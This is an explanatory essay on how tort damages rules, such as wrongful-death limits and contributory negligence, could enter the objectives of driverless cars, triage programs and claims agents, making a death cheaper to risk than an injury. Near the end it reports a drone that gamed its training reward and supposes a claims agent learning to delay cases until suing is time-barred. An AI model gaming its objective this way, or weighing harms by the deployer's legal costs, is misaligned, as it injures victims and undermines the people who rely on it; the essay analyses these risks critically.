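# How Liability Rules Can Push Autonomous Systems Toward Worse Harms

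## What does a liability rule charge for, and how are harms priced?

Liability law determines who pays when one party injures another, and how much. It now covers injuries involving autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, programs that settle insurance claims, and programs that rank patients waiting for treatment. The company that puts such a system into use, called the deployer, sets or accepts the system's objective, which is the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize. If the deployer builds the goal of low legal bills into that objective, the amounts courts award for different harms start to influence which harms the system risks.

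Take a car that must swerve one way or the other. Manoeuvre A carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. Manoeuvre B carries the same chance of leaving someone with a disabling injury. Suppose a court would award $2m for the death and $10m for the injury, largely because a disabled survivor may need decades of care and a dead person needs none. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| | A: death | B: disabling injury |
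|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Economic damages | $0.75m | $8m |
| Noneconomic damages | $1.25m | $2m |
| Total damages | $2m | $10m |
| Expected liability | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Expected liability is the probability of having to pay for a harm multiplied by the amount payable. In this example, the deployer pays whenever the harm occurs. The swerve is a harm tradeoff because avoiding one risk means running the other. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who cares about the law only for its penalties. A deployer that thought the same way would look only at the bottom row and choose A, saving $8,000 in expected liability but risking a death instead of an injury. Most people would call the death the worse harm. A price inversion occurs when the law charges less for the worse of two harms, and quite ordinary tort law can produce one.

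### Who has to pay

A tort is an act or omission that causes a harm for which the law gives a remedy, usually money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) illustrates the most common tort, negligence, with a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and kills someone. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. A defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated.

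The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak while nearby tugs could still have pumped the barge out. Judge Learned Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L. Hand thought it fair to require an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, because wartime traffic was constantly shifting the moored barges about, but he left open whether one was also required at night.

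If a sensor removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2m loss, P times L is $2,000. Leaving the sensor out is then negligent if it costs $1,500 but not if it costs $2,500. However, L in Hand's opinion is the gravity of the injury, which need not equal the damages a court later orders. If $2m is only the award for a death, and the death is a much greater loss than that, leaving out the $2,500 sensor may be negligent. A company that takes L to be the damages it would pay will still leave it out.

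Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The main example is product liability, under which a commercial seller pays for injuries caused by a defective product. The plaintiff must prove the defect but not carelessness. How far product liability covers software is unsettled, and Geistfeld (2025), in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, observes that courts are only starting to consider whether software is a product or a service. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue for applying negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on how AI is used and what kind of harm it causes.

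The choice of rule affects how much the size of an award matters. Suppose a precaution costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of a death from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and each death costs the company $2m. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers expected liability from $6,000 to $2,000. The $4,000 saving is less than the precaution's price, so the company does not buy it. Under negligence, if courts require the precaution, a company that takes it owes nothing for the deaths that still happen, so it saves the full $6,000 and buys the precaution. *Tort Damages* (Visscher, 2008) therefore concludes that negligence can produce proper care even when damages fall short of the harm. But if courts charge a careless company only for the deaths that its carelessness caused (2 in 1,000 here), the saving drops back to $4,000 and negligence loses its advantage, a point Visscher credits to Marcel Kahan.

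The victim's own conduct can also reduce the damages. Under contributory negligence, a plaintiff who was at fault to any degree recovers nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* lists four states that keep this rule: Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia. Nearly all the others use comparative negligence, which reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of the fault. Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws* counts about a dozen states with the pure form and more than thirty with a modified form, which bars recovery once the plaintiff's share reaches 50 or 51 percent. A pedestrian with a $10m injury who was 20 percent at fault collects $8m in New York and nothing in Maryland. At 60 percent fault, the pedestrian collects $4m in New York, which uses the pure form, and nothing in Ohio, which uses the modified form.

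### What an award contains

Compensatory damages are meant to make the plaintiff whole. They consist of economic damages for lost income and care costs, and noneconomic damages for pain, grief and lost enjoyment of life. In the swerving example, economic damages account for $7.25m of the $8m difference between the damages for the injury and those for the death.

Death complicates damages because the person with the best claim can no longer sue. English courts held from 1606 that nobody could recover damages for a person's death. Parliament changed this in 1846 for the victim's spouse, parents and children, and American states followed. A death can now give rise to two claims. A survival claim continues the dead person's own case, for losses and suffering between the injury and the death. A wrongful-death claim belongs to the victim's survivors and covers their own losses.

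The sums can be very small. In *Van Beeck v. Sabine Towing Co.* (1937), Justice Cardozo of the US Supreme Court considered a claim over the death of Edward Van Beeck, the second mate of a towboat that sank with everyone aboard in January 1930. He apparently died at once, so there was no claim for his suffering. He was unmarried, and the only beneficiary was his mother, who died in July 1931. A commissioner put her financial loss over those eighteen months at $700, which included nothing for the life itself, and the Court allowed her estate to pursue it.

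That case is old and arose under a federal statute for seamen, but many jurisdictions still have the same gap. According to Visscher, relatives in these jurisdictions recover funeral costs and lost financial support but often little or nothing for grief, and nobody recovers for the dead person's loss of life. Arkansas is one exception, having allowed an estate to sue for "loss of life" since 2001, according to *Legal Decisions Involving Standards for Damages in Wrongful Death and Personal Injury*.

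Courts occasionally award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In economic theory, these damages can also make up for cases in which injurers escape liability. Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* gives the example of manufacturers whose defective bolts are identified as the cause of only one in five of the accidents they produce. Unless the manufacturers expect to pay five times the damage in that one case, they have too little reason to prevent defects. Medicine has a similar problem. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, cites evidence that fewer than 6 percent of victims of medical negligence obtain compensation. At that rate, a $10m injury costs the negligent side less than $600,000 on average. Courts cannot raise punitive damages freely to fill such gaps, because a 2003 US Supreme Court ruling, summarised by Justia, required them to be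 reasonable and proportionate to the harm.

### Schedules, caps and the value of a statistical life

A damages schedule is a table that fixes the payment for each type or severity of injury in advance. England and Wales have one for whiplash from road accidents. For accidents since 31 May 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025) sets £275 for a whiplash injury lasting up to three months, rising to £4,830 for one lasting eighteen months to two years. A medical report supplies the expected duration, which determines the payment. Some schedules base the payment on wages instead of fixing a sum. The compensation table for US federal employees, which GovInfo publishes, allows 312 weeks' compensation for a lost arm and 160 for a lost eye. This is workers' compensation, which is separate from tort.

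A cap is a legal upper limit on damages. Legislatures can set one for a category of loss, a claimant, an incident or a defendant. California Civil Code section 3333.2 limits noneconomic damages in medical negligence suits, and for nonfatal injuries a single limit covers all the responsible health care providers together. According to the legal-information site AllLaw, the 2026 limits are $470,000 for injury and $650,000 for wrongful death. Unlike a schedule, a cap doesn't change awards below the limit.

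The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2m to prevent, on average, one death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Economists infer such values largely from choices people make about small risks. Officials use the figure to judge whether a regulation or a road improvement is worth its cost. The VSL is not what a court awards for a death, and the $14.2m figure is about seven times the $2m in the swerving example.

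### Compensating victims and deterring injurers

For damage to property, one payment can both compensate the owner and deter carelessness. A driver who carelessly does $3,000 of damage pays the owner $3,000, which makes the owner whole and makes the driver bear the full cost of the carelessness. According to Justia, injurers who expect to pay one more dollar for each additional dollar of injury have the right incentive, which is to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no others.

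Compensation and deterrence require different damages when money cannot replace what the victim lost, as in death. Arlen relays an argument by the economist David Friedman that no award can compensate a dead victim, because money has no value to a dead person, whatever the life was worth. Someone with no heirs would not buy life insurance, and would rather have a small sum while healthy than millions after death. So if damages exist only to compensate, the right payment for killing such a person is close to nothing. But damages that low would give a company almost no financial reason to avoid the death.

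For deterrence, Arlen instead uses the amount people would demand beforehand to accept the risk, divided by the expected number of accidents. This figure is similar to the VSL and comes to millions of dollars. The family need not receive all of it. Visscher points out that deterrence depends on what the injurer pays, regardless of who collects the money, and that the prospect of millions might even give relatives the wrong incentives. Several economists therefore propose that the injurer pay part of the sum to the state.

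How much a living victim should receive for noneconomic loss is more contested. One argument is that awards should match the insurance people would choose to buy. On this view, people would insure against lost income but not against pain, because pain does not usually make an extra dollar more useful. Justia cites as evidence that parents generally do not insure the lives of young children. Steven Croley and Jon Hanson, whose reply Visscher reports, cite life insurance on a child as an example of people buying cover for noneconomic loss, and they blame poor information and legal restrictions where people lack such cover. This dispute is about what victims should receive, and it is no reason to excuse injurers from paying for noneconomic harm. If a legislature cuts awards because victims are overinsured, it also weakens deterrence unless it collects the difference some other way.

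### What an objective is

A deployer's wish to save money affects a machine's choices only through the machine's objective, which takes different forms in different kinds of system. A planner, such as the software that picks a car's path, generates possible actions, estimates what each might cause, turns the estimates into a single cost and selects the action with the lowest. Its objective is an explicit formula, which for the swerve might be the chance of death times one weight plus the chance of injury times another. Because the two chances are equal, the planner selects A if death is weighted at $2m and injury at $10m, and B if death has any weight larger than injury's.

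A trained policy is a program, usually a neural network, that maps situations directly to actions. Engineers adjust the network over many trials until its actions score well on a reward, and that reward sets the weight given to each harm. A finished patient-ranking program would probably have no line setting a death at $2m. But if its reward had penalised the hospital's payouts, it could still rank patients as if it had one.

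An agent built on a language model gets part of its objective in words. A deployer might tell a claims agent to close files at the lowest total cost, including lawsuits. The agent's earlier training also affects how it interprets that instruction and what else it pursues. The instruction may contain no figure for any harm, so to learn how the agent weighs a delayed operation against a month's lost wages, someone would have to give it many cases and look at what it chooses.

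## How does a damages rule become part of a machine's objective?

An objective needs weights for different harms, and one source is the damages that courts award. These weights would work well enough for many accidents, because courts usually award more for severe injuries than for slight ones. They would work poorly for harms for which the law awards too little or nothing. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, argues that a profit-maximising firm tries to reduce only "justiciable" harm, meaning harm that a court would make it pay for. The firm has no financial reason to reduce other harms.

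Casey takes the idea from Holmes's 1897 essay on the "bad man". Holmes observed that the right penalties can make a bad man behave just like a good one. Without them, nothing restrains him. Casey expects companies to design robots that follow the same logic.

### Five teenagers and one passenger

In Casey's main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars, into the path of a self-driving car that cannot stop in time. The car can hit all five, or it can swerve so hard that it rolls over with its passenger inside. Either choice is likely to cause serious injury or death.

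Under strict liability, the company pays for whoever gets hurt. One payout is cheaper than five, so the car should swerve. In a state with contributory negligence, careless victims recover nothing. The company would owe nothing to the five teenagers, because they ran into traffic, but it would still have to pay the passenger. Hitting the teenagers would then be cheaper, even though the people, speeds and injuries are the same.

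Comparative negligence can produce the same reversal. Suppose each injury costs $1m, the company pays the passenger in full, and a court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the teenagers and the rest to the company.

| Rule | Cost of hitting the five | Cost of swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5m | $1m |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $1m |
| Pure comparative negligence | $2m | $1m |
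| Modified comparative negligence | $0 | $1m |

Under the pure form, hitting the teenagers becomes cheaper once their share of the fault passes 80 percent, because the company then pays less than a fifth of the cost of five injuries. Under the modified form, it becomes cheaper at around 50 percent, where the teenagers can no longer recover damages.

The example works only if the company owes the passenger something. If a court found the swerve a reasonable response to an emergency and awarded the passenger nothing, neither choice would cost the company anything in the contributory negligence state, so its legal costs would give it no reason to prefer either.

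Casey's real-world example is Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps cars close to the posted speed limit. Although a slightly different speed would change the risk to everyone on the road, most people assume that Tesla's engineers looked up the law rather than working out the morally best speed for each road. The example is weak evidence about the effect of damages, because a company worried only about safety or its reputation might also choose the speed limit.

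### Damages in place of harm

The argument can be put as a comparison between two sums. Let *a* be an action, such as a manoeuvre, a choice of sensor or a decision to reject an insurance claim. Let c(a) be its cost in equipment, time and lost business, and let pᵢ(a) be the probability that it leads to harm i. Dᵢ is the amount the deployer pays, on average, when harm i happens, and Hᵢ is the full size of the harm in money. A deployer that considers only its own costs minimises

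c(a) + Σ pᵢ(a)Dᵢ

while society would want it to minimise

c(a) + Σ pᵢ(a)Hᵢ

Because Dᵢ is an average, it includes the cases in which the victim collects nothing. For Casey's teenagers under contributory negligence, D is zero although H is unchanged. Casey draws the same contrast between Learned Hand's test, which counts the loss to society, and software designed for profit, which would count only the losses the company expects to bear.

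Di, Chen and Talley (2020) build a similar but more elaborate model in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*. In the model, a manufacturer chooses how good its cars' sensors are by weighing the cost of the sensors against its own share of expected crash losses. A lawmaker wants to minimise all crash losses plus everyone's spending on care, and tries to set a liability rule that brings the manufacturer's choice closer to that goal.

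Suppose damages come to 40 percent of the harm for every kind of injury. A precaution that prevents $5,000 of expected harm is worth $5,000 to society, but the deployer will pay no more than $2,000 for it, so it takes too little care overall. The deployer still ranks equally costly actions correctly, because c(a) drops out of the comparison and multiplying both expected harms by 0.4 doesn't change which is larger.

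Unequal fractions change the ranking. Suppose the deployer pays damages equal to 20 percent of harm 1 and all of harm 2. At equal cost, the deployer prefers to risk harm 1 whenever p₁D₁ is less than p₂D₂. Since D₁ is a fifth of H₁, the deployer accepts up to five times as much risk of harm 1 as society would. The size of the error is the ratio between the two fractions. Doubling every award would make the deployer spend more on safety overall, but it would not change that ratio, so the deployer would still rank equally costly actions wrongly.

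In the two-manoeuvre example, expected liability is $2,000 for A, which risks a death, and $10,000 for B, which risks a disabling injury. The planner keeps choosing A until A's chance of death exceeds five times B's chance of injury. If the chance of death rises to 4 in 1,000, A's expected liability is still only $8,000. Over 10,000 such swerves, the deployer would save $20m in expected liability by causing about 40 deaths instead of about 10 disabling injuries. Someone who thought the two harms equally bad would want the car to switch to B once death became more likely than injury, or once it became more than half as likely if they thought death twice as bad.

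These figures assume that the deployer pays whenever harm occurs. A negligence rule could remove the inversion. If a court decides that B was the reasonable swerve, the deployer owes nothing for an injury caused by taking B but $2m for a death caused by taking A, so B is cheaper. But the court has to discover that the car had a choice, compare the two risks by their harm rather than by the damages usually awarded, and do so predictably enough for the deployer to plan around it. If the court would accept either swerve as reasonable, the deployer owes nothing in either case.

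### Prohibitions and prices

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes two basic ways to program a machine to respect a legal rule. One is an IF-THEN statement, such as "if the light is red, do not enter the junction." The other is a negative weight, which counts against entering on red. Other considerations can outweigh it unless it is infinite, in which case it amounts to a prohibition. Lemley and Casey liken the IF-THEN statement to an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and the weight to ordinary liability.

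Suppose running a red light brings a 1 in 50 chance of a $200 fine and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash for which the company would pay $1m. The expected legal cost is $14: $4 for the fine and $10 for the crash. A planner that uses this figure as its penalty for running the light will run it whenever the time saved is worth more than $14 in its objective.

An absolute prohibition avoids that result but causes other problems. If a truck is about to hit the car from the side, driving through the red light may save the passenger's life. People understand that the rule has exceptions, but a programmer who uses an IF-THEN statement must list them all in advance. Lemley and Casey therefore expect machines to treat legal remedies as costs in the vast majority of applications. Such a machine is designed to act like Holmes's bad man, because it considers only the cost of running a red light, whereas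 a human driver may stop simply because the law requires it.

Rulebooks offer some middle ground. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method, which was developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook ranks rules by priority, and a lower rule gives way when it conflicts with a higher one. For instance, a car may cross a double line to avoid a crash, without anyone having to assign a dollar value to crossing the line. More recent work, such as *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), applies the approach to uncertain outcomes.

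A ranking can still bring liability into the objective. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. With only these two rules, the car would accept a terrible collision that was someone else's fault to avoid a slight one that was its own. A designer could prevent this by placing a rule about human injury above both, and Censi and colleagues suggest one that measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. They present their examples as illustrations, not as nuTonomy's exact specification.

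### Six routes into the objective

Damages can enter a machine's objective through explicit weights, training rewards, release thresholds, claims data, insurance premiums or written instructions. That these routes are possible doesn't show that deployers use them. Explicit weights are the simplest route, and anyone who can read the code can see the inversion in them.

A damages rule is harder to spot in a training reward, where somebody has to decide how many points the car loses for a crash in simulation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes some penalties that researchers set by hand and others that depend on the collision damage or the car's speed. It found that safety standards such as ISO 26262 don't define safety in a way that a designer could use in a reward. Some designs also penalise risk before a crash happens. *Balancing Progress and Safety*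 (2025), for example, uses a penalty based on the car's clearance from other vehicles and obstacles. A reward based only on payouts would not include this penalty, because a company normally pays no damages for a near miss.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reward measured in money that adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected, with deaths counted at the value of a statistical life. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system trained on such a reward. If a company adopted the idea but used its own average payouts instead of everyone's gains and losses, it would be minimising the first of the two sums above. Knox and colleagues also warn that leaving an outcome out of a reward makes the system indifferent to it. A payout-based reward would leave out any harm for which the victim cannot recover damages, such as the teenagers'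 injuries under contributory negligence.

A release threshold is the safety record that a new version must reach before the company puts it on the road. Knox and colleagues show that every collision penalty implies one, because at some crash rate the expected reward for driving equals the reward for staying parked. They calculated that rate for nine published reward functions. All nine thresholds would have allowed a higher crash rate than the estimated rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. The reward functions came from research projects, one of them a racing game, and low penalties can help a system learn, so the result does not show how companies respond to liability.

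The same method shows how payouts would shift a threshold. Suppose a taxi service earns 50 cents per kilometre before accident costs and pays an average of $100,000 per crash. It breaks even at one crash every 200,000 kilometres. If the average crash does $300,000 of harm, and the 50 cents is the whole benefit of the service, driving is not worthwhile until crashes fall to one every 600,000 kilometres.

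A dollar threshold can also favour the wrong version of the software. Suppose one version causes one death and five disabling injuries per 100 million kilometres, while another causes ten deaths and two disabling injuries. With the damages from the two-manoeuvre example, the first costs $52m and the second $40m. A company with a $45m limit would reject the first and release the second.

Nobody has to set a price on each harm if a program learns from claims data. Insurers have long used formulas to settle car accident claims, and a program can learn similar patterns from records of past payments. It also learns from the cases in which nobody paid, which according to Arlen include more than nine in ten injuries from medical negligence. A triage program trained to avoid payouts could learn that delaying patients who seldom sue costs little.

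Insurance can shield a deployer from the price of a harm. If the premium is flat, the deployer has little immediate reason to care which way its cars swerve. But an insurer that charges according to expected claims passes the price on. Suppose the cars face the two-manoeuvre choice 10,000 times a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm either way. Expected claims are $20m if the software selects A and $100m if it selects B, so the insurer will offer a much lower premium for A. The deployer's engineers may then choose A because it is cheaper to insure, without ever seeing the damages for a death or an injury.

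Written instructions can have a similar effect. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use a language model to turn requests such as "Please be quick" into weights for a driving planner. The model rates six considerations, including collision risk, on a scale up to 10, and the system divides each rating by the average of all six. If every rating starts at 5 and the model raises only the one for speed to 10, the weight on collision risk falls by about 14 percent, although its rating is still 5. An instruction that doesn't mention safety can therefore change the weight on collision risk. A separate, very large penalty for paths above a set risk threshold stays fixed. The passenger approves a plain-language description of the change in weights without seeing any numbers. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested the system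 only in simulation.

An agent that works mainly from text may get its legal concerns from its maker as well as its deployer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists three goals, including preventing serious harm to users and others and protecting OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm." OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents all three as part of what the company is trying to optimise for. Neither the harm goal nor the legal one sets a monetary value on a death or an injury. But if a deployer told a claims agent to minimise total costs and gave it access to the deployer's settlement records, the agent could estimate those values itself.

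### Where the translation can fail

Lemley and Casey doubt that a machine's objective will accurately reflect legal costs. A larger damages award has no effect on a machine unless its objective includes money or a proxy for it, and many objectives include neither. A parole program might minimise reoffending, and a surgical robot might maximise successful operations. Somebody has to convert the award into a weight the system can use, and companies will do this only if they expect to pay. When one company designs a system, another supplies its training data and a third operates it, each may assume another will be liable.

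Even a company that expects to pay may not know how much. Juries usually decide damages after the injury, and they disagree about what similar injuries are worth. Pricing harms in advance may also change the award, because jurors may be horrified to learn that the company did so. Programmers may resent interference from the legal department or see no reason to take the law into account. As a result, the weights in a real system could differ a good deal from the damages its deployer will owe.

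Machines that learn can also find unexpected ways to meet an objective. Lemley and Casey describe a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to leave the circle when it was far from the centre, because it would then be carried back. A penalty based on damages could have similarly unexpected effects. For example, a claims agent that loses points for each lawsuit might learn to delay cases until the time limit for suing has passed.

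Costs outside the courts may matter more than any of this. In his 2017 essay, Casey acknowledged publicity and consumer psychology but treated them as peripheral complications. Lemley and Casey later wrote that such costs could far outweigh legal liability. If buyers refuse a car that would sacrifice its driver to save a pedestrian, its maker may lose far more in sales than it saves in damages.

These costs could correct the inversion. In the two-manoeuvre example, the company would prefer B at equal odds only if a death cost it over $8m more in lost sales and bad publicity than a disabling injury. If a driverless car ran over and killed someone, the difference might well be that large. It probably would not be if a patient died after a triage program ranked them too low, because hospital patients often die of their illnesses and few people would suspect the ranking.

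### Decisions made in advance

Human drivers face the same damages rules but rarely have time to think about them. Lemley and Casey cite *French v. Dwiggins* (1984), an Ohio case about a fatal motorcycle accident. Around the time of the crash, a new statute had expanded what plaintiffs could recover for a wrongful death, but the court reasoned that the defendant could not have been expected to behave differently because of it. An engineer writing an objective does have time to look up the damages and act on them. Casey adds that engineers cannot put the decision off until the emergency, because leaving a situation out of the program still affects what the car will do in it.

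Software also makes the choice consistent. A hundred people facing the two swerves would react differently, mostly by reflex, while a hundred cars with the same software and sensor readings would generally all select A. The model by Di and colleagues reflects part of this difference. Its human drivers choose how careful to be in each kind of encounter, while the manufacturer sets the level of care for all its cars through a single investment in sensors.

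Even so, dramatic swerves will be rare. Lemley and Casey are more concerned with what they call "deliberate least-cost harms", which occur when a system has enough warning to choose between harmful outcomes but cannot avoid harm entirely. "Cost" here includes more than money, though a deployer that minimises expected liability would read it as money alone. Most of these choices look trivial, such as where to change lanes, how closely to follow another vehicle, or how much room to leave a cyclist on one side and a car on the other.

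Suppose a fleet of 50,000 cars passes between a cyclist and other traffic 365 million times a year. Driving slightly closer to the cyclist adds a 1 in 100 million chance of killing them on each pass. The fleet would then cause about 3.65 extra deaths a year, or $7.3m in damages at $2m each. If the extra distance from other cars prevents one disabling injury a year that would have cost $10m in damages, the deployer saves about $2.7m a year. A human driver would never notice the difference in risk, but a company with records of millions of passes might be able to measure it.

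Casey sees a hopeful side to this. If voters change what companies must pay by law for a harm, the companies have a reason to rewrite their software, and one update can change the behaviour of an entire fleet. Di and colleagues also predict that liability policy will strongly influence the weights manufacturers choose, though they did not observe this.

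## When does causing a death cost less than causing an injury?

A death tends to cost the liable party less than an injury when the survivor would have needed care for life. A survivor who can no longer work receives compensation for all lost wages, the cost of nursing and, to some extent, the years of pain. After a death, the family can claim only the share of lost wages that would have reached them, so the court subtracts the victim's personal spending. In some places, courts award nothing for the family's grief.

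The size of the gap depends on the victim. Take three people under a rule that pays families only for financial loss: a child of five, a parent of 40 and a retired person of 75. The parent earns $80,000 a year and spends $25,000 of it on personal needs. The retired person does housework worth $10,000 a year to the household. A funeral costs $15,000, and lifelong care costs $150,000 a year. The child would live another 60 years and work for 45 of them at the parent's wage. The parent would live another 30 years and work for 25, and the retired person would live another eight. Leaving out pain and interest, the damages come to roughly these sums (all illustrative):

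| Victim | If the victim dies | If the victim survives and needs lifelong care |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | $15,000 | $12.6m |
| Parent of 40 | $1.39m | $6.5m |
| Retired person of 75 | $95,000 | $1.2m |

The parent's death costs about a fifth as much as the parent's injury. The child's death is the cheapest outcome in the table, and the child's injury is the most expensive.

### How the law came to price death this way

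Under the English rule against suing over a death, the sooner an injured passenger died, the less a coach owner owed. The rule was two centuries old when Lord Ellenborough applied it in *Baker v Bolton* in 1808. Baker and his wife were riding on the roof of a stagecoach when it overturned. He was bruised, and she died in hospital about a month later. Lord Ellenborough told the jury that Baker could recover for his bruises, and for his distress and the loss of his wife's company until she died. He could recover nothing for losses after her death, although she had helped him run his public house. He received £100.

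Under Lord Campbell's Act, the 1846 statute that let families sue over a death, juries were to award damages in proportion to the injury the family suffered. The Act did not require that injury to be financial. Judges added that requirement in *Blake v Midland Railway* (1852), when they refused to let a jury compensate a widow for her grief.

England relaxed the rule slightly in 1982, when Parliament added a fixed payment for bereavement. The government raised it to £15,120 in 2020, about three times the top payment in the whiplash tariff. The payment goes to a spouse or partner, or to the parents of an unmarried child under 18. In the example above, the child's parents would receive it, but the grown-up children of a widowed 75-year-old would not.

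American law now generally allows damages for more of the losses from a death than English law does. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) reports that most American courts award damages for the family's distress and lost companionship and for the victim's pain before death, but generally not for what the victim lost by dying. Awards range from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions.

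The fund that Congress set up for families of the September 11 victims based each award on the victim's estimated lost wages, minus the victim's own consumption, and added $250,000 for every victim and $100,000 for a surviving spouse and for each surviving child. Posner and Sunstein report that families received about $2.1m on average, with awards ranging from $250,000 to $7.1m. The fixed amounts ensured that even the death of someone with no earnings and no dependants led to a substantial payment, which a rule based only on financial loss would not guarantee.

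### New York's financial-loss rule

New York passed the first American wrongful-death statute in 1847 and still lets families recover only their "pecuniary", or financial, losses. AP's *New York governor vetoes change to wrongful death statute* (2023) describes New York as one of just a few states that count only economic loss.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Grieving Families Act 2026*, explains how the rule works in practice. He represents bereaved families on Long Island, so he has an interest in larger awards, but his account follows the statute. When a child dies, the parents have no record of the child's wages, and the court subtracts what they would have spent on the child's upbringing from any support the child might have given them. A retired person's family can recover little beyond funeral expenses and lost household services. Lawyers value a stay-at-home parent's work at the cost of hiring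 people to do it, although the parent's children can also claim for lost guidance.

A survival claim also covers the victim's conscious pain, so a defendant pays less for an instant death than for a slow one. In the two-manoeuvre example, New York's rule would reduce the total damages for the death from $2m to $0.75m if all the noneconomic damages were for the family's grief.

Damages are also low when young adults without dependants die. Newsday reported on Ryan Kiess, a volunteer firefighter who died at 25 in a head-on crash in 2021. Because he had no spouse or children to support, the law valued his life less than a married stockbroker's.

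The state legislature has tried repeatedly to change this through the Grieving Families Act. The latest version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the estates, powers and trusts law* (2025), would have let families recover damages for "grief or anguish" and lost companionship. It passed the Senate 51 to 10 and then the Assembly, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 5 December 2025, her fourth veto of the Act in three years.

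Hochul objects mainly to the cost. Big I New York's *Gov. Hochul Vetoes "Wrongful Death" Bill* reports that her veto message warned of higher claim costs and insurance premiums. Big I New York, a group of insurance agents, had urged the veto on similar grounds. According to Insurance Journal (2023), Hochul offered a compromise in 2023 that would have exempted medical malpractice claims and victims over 18. It would have raised the damages for killing a child on the road but not through medical malpractice, and it would not have raised them for killing a retired person.

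The Act did not pass in 2026 either. Horner (2026), in *The 2026 legislative session staffers to a close*, reports that both houses finished their session in the first week of June, and Tenenbaum wrote on 12 June that they had not passed a fifth version.

Had the Act passed, it would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. It would have let families recover damages for their grief but, as in most states, not for the victim's loss of life. In the table above, a jury would have to award the parents more than $12.5m for their grief for the child's death to cost as much as the child's injury.

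### Children and retired people

In *Dead Children*, Williams (2016) reviews bioethics research, surveys and studies of what consumers buy, and finds that people will spend about twice as much to protect a child as an adult facing the same risk. The ratio holds in the United States, Sweden, the Philippines and rural Bangladesh, and for harms as slight as a cold. Williams concludes that damages should be about twice as high for child victims as for adults if the aim is deterrence. In the illustrative table, by contrast, the child's death costs about a ninetieth as much as the parent's.

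Williams answers the objection that children and adults deserve equal protection by arguing that everyone is a child once, so extra protection for children moves safety from one part of each life to another and doesn't favour some people over others. But the financial-loss rule sets damages for a child's death far too low even if that death counts the same as an adult's, which is how US safety regulators generally treat it, as Posner and Sunstein point out.

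The retired are a harder case, because someone could argue that a death at 75 takes away fewer years of life than a death at 40, so the injurer should pay less. That argument cannot justify New York's rule, which bases damages on financial loss. If the rule were based on years lost, the five-year-old's death would lead to the highest damages of the three.

For a deployer, the table's figures are prices for whole groups of people. A planner that used them as weights would accept about 90 times as much risk of killing the child as of killing the parent. It would have to distinguish children from adults, but designers already have good reason to build that ability into cars, since children move less predictably. A triage program would normally have each patient's age on file.

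### What malpractice payments show

The statutes predict that deaths will often be cheaper than severe injuries, and payment records can test this. The US National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register, records malpractice payments on behalf of individual practitioners. Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, studied reports about physicians who had allegedly left an object inside a patient, treated the wrong body part or the wrong patient, or carried out the wrong procedure. These are some of the payments from 2004 to 2025, in 2025 dollars:

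| Alleged injury | Payments | Median | Middle half of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor temporary injury | 2,536 | $44,915 | $23,092–$99,696 |
| Minor permanent injury | 1,063 | $128,057 | $55,366–$265,185 |
| Significant permanent injury | 668 | $337,644 | $157,334–$652,394 |
| Major permanent injury | 321 | $401,178 | $175,278–$918,550 |
| Quadriplegia, brain damage or lifelong care | 32 | $1,042,945 | $382,506–$1,418,369 |
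| Death | 436 | $261,678 | $118,084–$551,266 |

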